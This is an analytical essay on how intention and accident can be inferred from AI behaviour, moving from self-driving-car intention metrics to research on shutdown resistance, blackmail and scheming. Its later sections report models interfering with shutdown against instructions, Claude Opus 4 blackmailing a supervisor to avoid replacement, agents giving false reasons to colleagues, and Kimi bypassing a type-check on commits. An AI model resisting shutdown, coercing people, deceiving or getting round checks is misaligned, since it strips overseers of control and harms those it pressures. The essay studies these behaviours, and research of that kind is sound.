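| Moment | P<sub>min</sub> | P<sub>max</sub> | P | Agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps off the kerb | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Car reaches the slippery part | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
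| Just before impact | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

The average agency is 0.35, and the weighted quotient is

(0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0) / (0.80 + 0.20 + 0.05) ≈ 0.70

A plain average of the quotients would be only 0.43. Just before impact, this driver does everything a driver could to avoid the collision, but by then it makes hardly any difference, so those moments get very little weight.

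In the experiments, if the average agency was at least 0.5, a quotient of at least 0.75 was counted as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. All other cases, including the invented example, were undecided. Cano Córdoba calls these thresholds reasonable but arbitrary, and wants everyone involved to agree on them beforehand.

### Collisions that never happened

In the simulated crash, the driver's intention quotient was 0.73, but the average agency was only 0.18. On that road, with that truck, even a very careful driver would have had little chance of avoiding the pedestrian. The researchers therefore generated counterfactual scenarios that kept the movements of the car and the pedestrian the same but varied where the road was slippery, how slippery it was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. Each altered sequence still had to be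 possible and end in a collision. They calculated the driver's chance of a collision in every state of each sequence.

They added five scenarios at a time until they could decide or reached the limit of 100. They repeated this for two other drivers. All three drivers were written by hand, so the right answers were known in advance.

| Driver | Scenarios needed | Average agency | Intention quotient | Result |
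|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the end of the street, but hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.64 | 0.53 | Undecided |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Evidence against intention |

The method classified the hostile and cautious drivers as their designer intended, but the test was small, with only three handmade drivers on one street. Cano Córdoba says a thorough validation would compare the results with people's judgements. To use the method on a real car, investigators would also need an accurate model of the street and a way to translate a neural network's behaviour into that model.

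The driver that ignores pedestrians neither seeks a collision nor avoids one, so the undecided result is sensible. Cano Córdoba suggests that middling quotients can indicate recklessness or negligence. But people might be reluctant to call this driver's collisions accidents, because a driver can have no aim of hitting anyone and still take no care to avoid it.

A more serious difficulty is that 20 of the 21 scenarios used against the hostile driver never happened. They are good evidence that the driver is hostile, but weaker evidence that it hit this pedestrian on purpose. If the road was so slippery that nobody could have stopped, even a hostile driver may have hit the pedestrian by accident.

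Philosophers have long discussed a human version of this case. Louis is on his way to kill his uncle. He becomes so agitated that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't kill him intentionally. An investigator who put Louis in twenty other situations with his uncle would find plenty of accurate evidence that Louis intended to kill him, but none of it would show whether Louis hit him intentionally.

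### Aims and side effects

The intention quotient can also be high for unintended side effects. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) imagine that Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If Bob's only options are to light the fire or not, lighting it raises the chance that the car is destroyed from 0 to 1. The agency quotient and the intention quotient for destroying the car are therefore both 1, the strongest possible evidence of intention, even though Bob doesn't care about the car.

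Ward and colleagues instead propose that, roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been at least as good for the agent, had that action also been certain to cause the outcome.

Suppose Bob values the insurance money at 100 and losing the garage at -20, and cares about nothing else. Lighting the fire is then worth 80 to him and doing nothing is worth 0. If he were going to get the money whether or not he lit the fire, doing nothing would be worth 100 and he would have no reason to light it, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed whether or not he lit the fire, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still light it, so destroying the car is a side effect.

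Bob's case doesn't fit neatly into either intentional or accidental harm. He destroys the car knowingly, so it isn't a mistake in Google DeepMind's sense, and few people would call it an accident. Lawyers sometimes call almost certain side effects indirectly intended, but Ward and colleagues define only direct intention, which requires the agent to want the outcome for its own sake or as a means to something else.

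The same test could distinguish between two cars that speed through a crosswalk and hit a pedestrian, one in order to hit them and the other to get a patient to hospital. If another vehicle were certain to hit the pedestrian anyway, the first car would no longer have a reason to speed, but the second still would.

### More than one reason

The idea builds on a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They start from an agent's probabilities and its utilities, which measure how much it values each outcome. They noticed that a simple version of the test fails when an agent has several reasons to act. Suppose someone plants a bomb to kill two people, Rufus and Sibella, and values each death at 50. If Rufus were going to die anyway, the bomb would still be worth planting to kill Sibella, and if Sibella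 were going to die anyway, it would still be worth planting to kill Rufus. The simple test would therefore count neither death as intended.

They look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove the reason to act. The bomber intends both deaths because the bomb would be pointless if both were guaranteed, but not if only one were. The set has to be the smallest because otherwise any side effect could be added to it and count as intended.

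Ward and colleagues keep this solution but object to another part of the definition, under which an agent intends the best outcome it thinks possible. They imagine a recommendation program that gets credit whenever a user watches. It gets the most credit when the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't cause. The earlier definition would count only these cases as intended. Ward and colleagues require that, as the agent understands the situation, it could have affected the outcome.

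Both definitions depend on which variables someone uses to describe the situation. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables, the person who diverts it intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, the person intends the death. They think a single variable is appropriate for someone who can't imagine the hit without the death. So the right variables depend on how the agent sees the situation.

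### Did GPT-4 intend to make the user say "banana"?

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, which doesn't require access to the agent's beliefs or utilities. An investigator fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. If it does, the agent intended the outcome, subject to the same rule about the smallest set. Kenton and colleagues also look for changes in behaviour when they test whether something is an agent, but Ward and colleagues' test is meant to identify what a particular action was for.

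They applied it to published results on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One system had trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin in front of the system, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not in itself a sufficient reason for what it did. Another system, trained with coins in many places, changed course when the coin was right in front of it, which counts as evidence that it intended to get the coin.

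For GPT-4, the researchers fixed outcomes by changing the prompt.

| Situation | GPT-4's response | Change to the prompt | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | Advises calling for emergency help | An ambulance is on the way | Recommends aspirin, barring an allergy |
| GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana" | Hints at a long yellow fruit | The user has said "banana" | Stops hinting |
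| The same | The same | The user has said "apple" | Keeps hinting |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making an explosive | Translates them | The user adds that they already know how to make it, and names it | Refuses |

The "banana" results are fairly convincing, because the change to "apple" works as a control, showing that GPT-4 wasn't just reacting to the user's mention of a fruit. In another version, GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" first and then moved on, as one would expect if "monkey" was a means to "banana".

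The translation result is a problem because, taken at face value, it means that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, as it stopped helping once the user had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with the explosive until the user named it, much as Louis didn't connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Or it may have made the connection all along, but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned the explosive openly. In that case, they think the help might have been intentional.

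A control like "apple" would help here too, one that names the explosive without suggesting that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the refusal would have nothing to do with the guaranteed outcome. But that wouldn't show which of the two explanations is right, since either could account for a reaction to the name.

These demonstrations use a handful of conversations with an older model, so they don't measure how often it behaves this way. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that a language model's actions are often implicit in its text. It is clear whether a car has braked, but someone has to decide whether two differently worded replies are the same action. Ward and colleagues assume that a model has changed its behaviour if the meaning of its reply has changed.

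### A pedestrian the car never detected

Suppose the car's camera never detected the pedestrian. Most people would say that the car didn't hit the pedestrian intentionally, whatever else was wrong with it.

The intention quotient gives this result only if the investigator compares the driver with the right set of other drivers. In the first row of the invented table, the driver's chance of a collision was 0.74, and the possible chances for other drivers ranged from 0.10 to 0.90. The agency and the quotient were both 0.80, which is evidence of intention. But those other drivers could respond to the pedestrian's position. Suppose the investigator instead uses drivers that have the same faulty camera and can choose only how fast to approach the crosswalk, and that their chances range from 0.55 to 0.75. The quotient rises to 0.95, but the agency falls to 0.20, so the evidence is no longer sufficient.

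The definition permits this restriction because investigators choose which drivers to include, but they have to know what the car could perceive. Cano Córdoba and colleagues mention imprecise sensors and limited views as reasons not to demand a quotient of exactly 1. Lenient thresholds can allow for a slightly blurred camera, but not for one that misses the pedestrian.

The quotient also cannot distinguish a driver that never detects pedestrians from one that detects them and doesn't care. Both would act the same in every state, so both would score the same as the driver that ignored pedestrians in the experiment. In the thesis, Cano Córdoba accepts a similar limitation for a car that misreads "30" on speed signs as "80". The car speeds in every 30 km/h zone, though its internal records would show that it was only trying to drive at the limit. Cano Córdoba calls this "functionally equivalent"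 to deliberate speeding and argues that other road users face the same danger either way.

A car that speeds because it misreads a sign is as dangerous as one that speeds deliberately, but the two behave alike only on ordinary roads. If someone replaced the sign with a clearer one, the first car would slow down and the second would not. Similarly, if someone repaired a faulty camera, a car that had failed to detect pedestrians would start braking for them, but a car that was indifferent to them would not.

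Ward and colleagues' subjective definition applies more directly to a pedestrian the car didn't detect. If the car's own model of the world contains no pedestrian, hitting one can't be among its reasons for accelerating. But an investigator needs to know that model to apply the definition, and can't always safely use the behavioural definition instead. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always chooses the best policy, however its surroundings change, and that switches policies only when it gains by doing so. A car that can't detect pedestrians generally won't meet this condition if it gains by avoiding them. The proof therefore doesn't cover the cases of ignorance and false belief that people most want to call accidents or mistakes.

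### Beliefs without looking inside

Both methods were supposed to identify accidents from behaviour, but both need an assumption about what the car perceived or believed. Cano Córdoba even describes the model of the street as a model of the agent's knowledge. So it might seem that we need the internal-representation reading after all.

A behaviourist can accept that accidents depend on beliefs and look for those beliefs in further behaviour. Cano Córdoba connects this method with Davidson's principle of charity, on which an interpreter must bring in outside assumptions to make sense of an agent. An investigator can test one such assumption by repairing the camera and watching what the car does, without having to find a representation of a pedestrian.

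Several results support this reply. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, prove that if an agent's preferences among possible interventions satisfy certain axioms, an observer can work out what the agent believes about causes and effects. Those beliefs can be false, as the case of the undetected pedestrian requires. Sometimes only one set of causal beliefs fits the preferences. But the observer needs to know the agent's preferences over every intervention it could make, including conditional ones such as "if the road is wet, brake". A car can't state its preferences, so investigators would have to infer them from a huge number of simulated choices.

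Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an observer can recover how an agent's environment works from the agent's choices alone. The observer offers it either-or goals, and its choice reveals which goal is more likely to succeed. Suppose the agent can pursue goals with up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If some event really has probability *p*, the error in the recovered probability is at most

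√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For *p* = 0.5, *n* = 51 and an agent that always does as well as possible, this bound is 0.1. But the proof assumes that the agent observes everything relevant, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian hidden behind a truck. Richens and colleagues also say that they can't make deeper claims about what the agent knows. Their method recovers how the world works. To recover how the agent believes it works, they would have to assume that the agent acts nearly optimally given those beliefs.

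Smolin and Wilder (2026) provide the most practical support in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. They asked 16 questions about each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

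For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Less capable models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable difference. Investigators could in principle do the same with a car, inferring from its steering and horn how likely it "thought" a pedestrian was, then checking whether that number predicts its braking. Smolin and Wilder tested only questions with two possible answers. Their success also doesn't show that any single state inside a model corresponds to the number, though a behaviourist doesn't need there to be one.

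These methods work best for beliefs that show up in many choices, and are less helpful for explaining what happened on one occasion. Suppose a car fails to brake for one pedestrian in 50. Half of these failures happen because the camera randomly misses the pedestrian, and half because the program that controls the brakes randomly ignores a correct detection. Thousands of reruns could establish how often each fault occurs, but not which one caused a particular collision. A record of what the detector reported at the time could show which fault was responsible. A behaviourist might call that record behaviour by a part of the car, but getting it still requires looking inside the car.

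## Do models that resist shutdown try to survive?

In 2025, researchers at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research warned language models that the computer they were running on was about to shut down, and some of the models interfered with the shutdown. These models may have been trying to survive, or they may only have been trying to finish their tasks, which they couldn't do once the computer was off. A single run is consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the situation and see what the system does, as with the car whose camera failed.

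### An interrupted maths quiz

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, it saw a notice that the next use of the command would shut the computer down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it prevented the shutdown and went on to answer more questions.

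In an early round of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown 79 times, while Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never did. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports how often the three most capable models in the full study, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted under different wordings of the user's prompt.

| What the prompt told the model about shutdown | How often models resisted |
|---|---|
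| Nothing | 88% to 95% for all three |
| Allow it | GPT-5 0%, o3 2%, Grok 4 72% |
| Allow it even if the task is unfinished | Grok 4 67% |
| Allowing it takes priority over every other instruction | Grok 4 2% |

Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction not to interfere with shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. They had expected the reverse, because OpenAI trains its models to put developers' instructions above users'. In the worst case, a model interfered 97% of the time despite being explicitly told not to.

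The Palisade researchers also tested whether survival mattered to the models. When they changed "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down", o3 resisted less often, but the other models didn't. When they added a warning that this was the only copy of the model and that it would never run again, every model resisted substantially more often. This is their best evidence for a wish to survive, though they thought the models had probably recognised the warning as fiction.

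Asking the models afterwards didn't settle why they had resisted shutdown. Many said they had needed to complete the task, but one said it had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when it had actually been instructed to allow it.

### What Gemini wrote before it resisted

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, rebuilt the experiment and read the chain of thought of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that had sometimes resisted. Under their stricter measure, a model complied only if its very next action was to ask for another problem and so trigger the shutdown. A model that first tried to save its work failed. They ran each version 1,000 times.

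| Version | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The prompt says to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The prompt puts shutdown above the task and says how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original prompt, but shutdown comes after the task is done | 100% |

In the second version, whenever Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress. In 89% of these failures, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the notice was part of the challenge and that the real puzzle was to get around it. Sometimes Gemini stopped acting because it treated stopping as the way to accept a shutdown, so the new prompt included an instruction to keep asking for problems.

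OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs in each of the last three versions. With no failures in 1,000 runs, a true failure rate above about 0.3% is unlikely for that prompt. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and they accept that the models may have a mild preference for survival. They argue that instructions affect behavior so much in this experiment that it can't reveal a small preference of that kind.

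They concluded that the results are better evidence of accidents than of misalignment. An accident here is harm that results from ambiguous instructions and that neither the user nor the model intended. This conclusion fits the runs in which Gemini mistook the notice for part of a puzzle. It was wrong about what the user wanted, so its resistance was a mistake in Austin's sense. But if training had given Gemini a habit of putting unfinished tasks above instructions to stop, the resistance would count as misalignment under the definition that Shah and colleagues had published at the same company, because the habit would be an intrinsic reason that no designer would endorse.

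### How ambiguous was the instruction?

Some readers of the reanalysis thought the original instruction was clear enough. One compared it to telling someone taking a maths quiz to let go of their pen if anybody comes to take it. Few people would respond by hiding the pen. A defender of the reanalysis compared it instead to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early. Many players would assume the announcement was part of the game.

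The escape room explains Gemini's confusion, but it's less help with the models that kept resisting when the instructions were clearer. In Palisade's early experiments, the model codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of runs, although the prompt told it to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished. Grok 4 did so in 67% of runs under similar wording. That instruction covers the conflict between finishing the task and allowing shutdown. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own version of the experiment, those prompts also worked less well than the ones Rajamanoharan and Nanda had written. So ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, unless an instruction counts as ambiguous whenever a model fails to follow it.

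Training may explain some of the rest. Developers train reasoning models on huge numbers of tasks whose answers a program can check, and reward correct answers. One commenter suspected that the models were acting as though a hidden grader would score them at the end, and rewrote the prompt to say that solving problems would earn points until a shutdown notice appeared, after which only the shutdown would. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini did so once. When the commenter added a line like Palisade's warning that the model would never run again, no model avoided shutdown more than twice in 100 runs. This suggests that the warning had increased avoidance mainly where the prompt left the models room to put the task first.

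Another objection accepts that the models were trying to finish their tasks but denies that this is reassuring. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Staying in operation is one of them, because a system that has been switched off can't do its task. On this view, a model that prevents a shutdown to protect its task is already preserving itself, though narrowly and temporarily. To preserve itself more generally, it would only have to apply the same reasoning to other tasks, and nobody would need to have given it a desire to survive.

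Nanda accepted the narrow version but thought it much less worrying than a goal that a model carries from one conversation to the next. If a model adopts whatever goal its prompt gives it, developers can add a rule that shutdown always comes first. The critics expected this to fail as a general remedy, because nobody can list in advance every harmful action that might help with a task. Thorstad points out a gap in the argument from instrumental convergence. A system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, so it won't necessarily pursue survival overall just because survival would serve one of them. The prompt experiments support his point, since the same models let the computer shut down when another instruction took priority over the maths.

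Thorstad also gives reasons not to infer from the Palisade results that future systems will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. Palisade used only one task, the task involved no significant harm, and most of the resistance that continued after clearer instructions came from one model, Grok 4. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because it rests on tests that put the instructions in the user's message, and models obeyed less when the instruction was in the system prompt.

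### Blackmail and one line of a prompt

The best-known evidence for a survival drive comes from a simulation described in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, in which Claude Opus 4 had access to a company's emails. It could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and was going to shut it down that afternoon. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic then removed the conflict over goals by changing the emails to describe a replacement model that had exactly the same priorities and would simply perform better. Most of the models tested still blackmailed. Some wrote that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others wrote that the new model might not really have the same priorities, and some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected that the blackmail came from a combination of a desire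 to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

Zvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* records a dispute in which critics blamed a single line of the prompt for pushing the model towards protecting itself. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers behind the study, replied that the behaviour persisted without the line, and Zvi added that many other models had behaved similarly. Hopman and colleagues later found that removing one line of the prompt reduced the blackmail rate in Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%.

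Both sides can use this result. Nearly four-fifths of the blackmail depended on the line, which is hard to reconcile with a strong and stable drive to survive. But a blackmail rate of 18% is still high, and the line doesn't explain it. A drive to survive needn't explain it either. Anthropic (2026) describes an incident outside the laboratory in which an autonomous AI agent proposed a change to a software library and a volunteer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Nobody had threatened to shut the agent down, so coercion by itself is poor evidence of a wish to survive.

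Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that in these tests Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs, but every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a rate of zero. *From 8B to Frontier*, which tested 22 models from nine developers, also found that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had largely stopped blackmailing. This may be partly because newer models are better at recognising a test. Anthropic says it was unclear at first what caused the failures, so the improvement doesn't show which motive, if any, the new training removed.

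### The comparison with ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute think that research on scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their developers don't want, is repeating old mistakes. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a new phrase. They had raised her like a child and wrote down the most impressive things she did, but they had no estimate of how often such combinations would come up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes, recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that Nim's trainers had been cueing him without realising it, much as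 Clever Hans's handler had cued the horse. In his longest "sentence", of 16 signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. The earlier studies couldn't rule out Terrace's less exciting hypothesis that the animals made signs more or less at random until the treat arrived.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of scheming: a reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, no agreed theory of what would count as scheming, and mental vocabulary that the results don't support. One example is a paper's claim that language models often "know" when researchers are evaluating them. The models had been asked to sort transcripts into tests and ordinary conversations. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a network can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

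Summerfield and colleagues discuss a model that is instructed both to answer as many questions as possible and to let itself be shut down, and that sometimes follows one instruction and sometimes the other. They compare it with a hypothetical model that is instructed to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and wavers between them. They regard the dessert case as formally equivalent to many of the reported findings, yet nobody would see a threat to humanity in it.

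The full Palisade study ran 100,000 trials with many variations of the prompt, so its evidence isn't anecdotal. The dessert objection is stronger, because it suggests a control that would isolate survival as a motive. If models ignore an instruction to drop a dessert about as often as an instruction to allow shutdown, we don't need a special motive to explain why they resist shutdown. Still, a model that treats an order to stop as one consideration among several is a safety problem whatever its motive. The cover story affects how much harm could follow.

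Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor. Someone who plays a gangster convincingly hasn't shown that they would hurt anyone offstage. The comparison applies most directly to the blackmail study and to the warning that a model would never run again, both of which read like fiction. It is less reassuring when the model controls real software, because an actor knows what is part of the performance, while Gemini was often unsure whether the shutdown notice was part of a game.

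### What kind of claim needs what kind of evidence

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the criticism more systematic. They point out that the same output could come from following unclear instructions, playing a role, a learned habit such as finishing the task, or a real internal goal. They distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate under stated conditions. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has some harmful effect in realistic settings. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and requires interventions that could rule out other explanations. Researchers often have only the first kind, but readers take words such as "deception" or "self-preservation" as claims that require the third.

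By this standard, the Palisade experiments show convincingly that some models interfere with shutdown, but they don't show that the models do so to survive. Gupta and colleagues describe the study as an investigation of self-preservation. That is a little unfair, because its title attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks, and "shutdown resistance" is a fairly neutral name for what the models did.

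For the third kind of evidence, Gupta and colleagues allow the cause to be a condition in the prompt rather than a state inside the network, if researchers change that condition and test the alternatives. Researchers did this in the reanalysis by moving the shutdown to after the task. The result is therefore evidence that the unfinished task caused the resistance, although it doesn't identify any state inside Gemini.

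Gupta and colleagues consider the objection that waiting for better evidence could be dangerous, as it was with tobacco. They answer that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further investigation, and that people can act on uncertain evidence without describing it as settled. They would allow mental vocabulary as long as each study defines it by something observable.

### Predicting the second half of a run

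The strongest defence of words like "trying" is that they are useful. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) studied AI agents that divided up work on behalf of the employees of an imaginary company. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had said in private messages that they wanted to avoid working with Bob because of harassment. One of them had to work with him, and their agents had instructions not to reveal anything private. Nobody told the agents to keep their employees away from Bob, but 135 of 140 tried to, and 107 of these gave false or misleading reasons.

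Taraz and colleagues know the objections of Summerfield's and Gupta's groups but still use words such as "deceive", appealing to Dennett's intentional stance. An observer who infers what an agent is trying to achieve from the first half of a run can forecast the second half far better than one who does not. They do not claim that the agent has the mental states these words would imply in a person.

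One of their experiments shows how a control can support such an attribution. Alice wanted to avoid Bob. A colleague asked her for help at four o'clock, and Bob then proposed a meeting at the same time. Some models' agents accepted the colleague's request and told the others that Alice was busy. When Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, her agent usually asked the colleague to move. The goal of avoiding Bob explains this difference, while a preference for keeping appointments doesn't.

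When agents made false claims, an observer could be fairly sure what they were trying to do but much less sure what they "knew". Forty-one agents made such claims, and 20 of them had first acknowledged in their chain of thought that the claim was false. Eighteen of those 20 then reasoned their way out of that doubt before sending the message. Taraz and colleagues say it's often difficult to establish whether an agent holds a particular belief at a given moment, or did something intentionally.

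This defence justifies saying that a model is trying to do something, but it doesn't support saying that the model is trying to survive. During the quiz, "trying to finish" and "trying to survive" both predict that a model will interfere with the shutdown. After the quiz, only "trying to survive" predicts interference, and all three models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested let the computer shut down every time. If predictive success justifies these descriptions, "trying to finish" is the better one.

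### "Goal-like behaviour"

A more cautious proposal is to add "-like" to the disputed words and say that a model shows "goal-like behaviour" or "deception-like behaviour". Its proponent wants to describe outputs without implying that the model has a goal of its own, and hopes researchers will look for simple explanations first. Safety measures have to deal with the effects of the behaviour whether or not the model has such a goal.

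A critic asked when we can drop the suffix. We say that a bird laid an egg, not that it exhibited egg-laying behaviour, and that a computer calculated a sum. The proponent replied that we can drop it once someone has proved that the system has the capacity the plain word implies. The dispute is then about what that capacity is, and the behavioural and internal-representation readings differ on this. Someone who holds the behavioural reading may think the forecasts in *Trilemma* are proof enough.

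The suffix "-like" also doesn't separate the two explanations of shutdown resistance, because the same run is both "survival-like" and "finishing-like". A headline about survival-like behaviour would mislead readers almost as much as one about survival. It would be more informative to say what the model did, what it stopped doing when the researchers changed the prompt, and what they haven't yet tried.

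### Survival or the task?

On the behavioural reading, the two descriptions differ in what a model would do if it could survive without completing the task, or complete the task without surviving. Ward and colleagues' test for intention suggests that we can distinguish them by guaranteeing one outcome and seeing whether the model still acts.

| Situation | Trying to finish | Trying to survive |
|---|---|---|
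| Shutdown comes after the task is done | Allows it | Resists |
| Another system is certain to finish the task | Allows shutdown | Resists |
| A notice cancels the task but leaves the model running | Resists | Allows it |
| The only way to finish is to shut down | Shuts down | Leaves the task undone |

The results in the first situation suggest that models resist shutdown to finish the task. The blackmail experiment with an equally suitable replacement resembles the second situation, and its results lean towards models trying to survive. But some models doubted that the replacement would do the job, so as they saw it, the task might not get done. A better experiment would let the model check the replacement's work before the shutdown. It would also use dull, realistic prompts and many different tasks, because an apparent drive to survive that shows up in only one story may be a product of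 that story.

Researchers would also have to say what survival means for a language model. Switching off one computer doesn't delete the weights, and other copies may still be answering other users. A model that wanted its weights to last should resist much less when a backup exists, while one that wanted the present conversation to continue should resist even if there are thousands of copies. Palisade's warning about the only copy threatened both the weights and the conversation, and included an announcement that the model would never run again, so a model's response to it can't show which of the two it wanted to preserve.

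On the internal-representation reading, even a perfect set of such results would be indirect evidence. A model would be trying to survive only if a state inside it represented its own continued operation as something to bring about and led it to interfere with shutdown. Activity related to shutdown wouldn't be enough to show this, since the notice in the prompt already mentions shutdown. Researchers would have to find separate states for "this system keeps running" and "these problems get solved", and suppress them one at a time. If the resistance stopped only when they suppressed the state for solving the problems, the model was trying to finish the task. If it stopped only when they suppressed the state for continuing to run, and that state also drove resistance when there was no task left, that would be good evidence that the model was trying to survive for its own sake. They would also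 need to check that the state concerned the model itself and not a character it was writing about.

Suppressing either state might stop the resistance. If so, the model would be trying to stay in operation because it was trying to finish, just as GPT-4 steered a user towards "monkey" as a step towards "banana". Bostrom's argument requires only this kind of trying, which the reanalysis doesn't rule out.

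## When a coding agent skips the work, is it a mistake?

Coding agents sometimes skip the tedious part of a job. Whether that is a mistake seems to depend on what the agent knew. It may have misunderstood the instructions, or understood them and done something easier.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses the term "model forensics" for investigating why a model took a worrying action. Suppose a company catches its coding agent deleting the code that monitors it. If the agent was confused and perhaps only wanted to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape the monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, so the company needs stronger and more expensive protection.

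The investigators list ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation, including the shutdown experiment with Gemini. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results when the ones it received contained fake defamatory claims about Anthropic. The model had been trained to ignore attacks planted in its input and treated the claims as one, although its behaviour looked like deception.

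### Kimi and the type errors

Their most detailed case concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi had to give a code library a type checker, a program that looks for mismatched kinds of data, such as text where the code needs a number. It had to make the checker run automatically before every commit (a change saved to the project's history), then add and commit a small marker file. But the library already contained many type errors, so the checker blocked the commit. Kimi could fix them all first, or violate the prompt and get the commit through some other way. It used a workaround in 13% of runs.

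In its chain of thought, Kimi often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. It also wrote justifications, for example that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The investigators used these remarks to form hypotheses rather than treating them as a confession, then worked out what each hypothesis predicted.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi doesn't want to do the work | The fewer errors there are, the less often it uses a workaround | The rate fell smoothly |
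| Kimi mistakenly thinks it shouldn't fix the errors | Asked about the case in the third person, it sometimes advises against fixing them | It never did |
| Kimi knows the developer would disapprove | It chooses a narrow review, which would miss the workaround, more often than after honest work | It never did |

The first result could also be explained by Kimi sincerely judging that fixing the errors was outside the scope of its job. A builder who comes to hang a picture and finds the wall rotten may conclude that the client didn't ask for a new wall, and the more rot there is, the more reasonable that conclusion becomes. If Kimi was making a similar judgement, workarounds would also become rarer as the number of errors fell. The third-person question helps to rule this out, because Kimi always recommended fixing the errors. Together the two results make a fairly good case for unwillingness.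 *Model Incrimination*, the 2026 paper behind the post, concludes that Kimi has a real disposition to choose actions that take less effort.

The investigators trust the third result less. Kimi may have suspected a test, not understood what the two kinds of review would reveal, or had some other motive for not hiding the workaround. Only 13% of runs had a workaround, so 100 runs would provide about 13 cases, and a slight tendency to hide them would be easy to miss. The investigators' verdict was "real laziness, but no substantial evidence of misalignment", and they added that they could easily be wrong.

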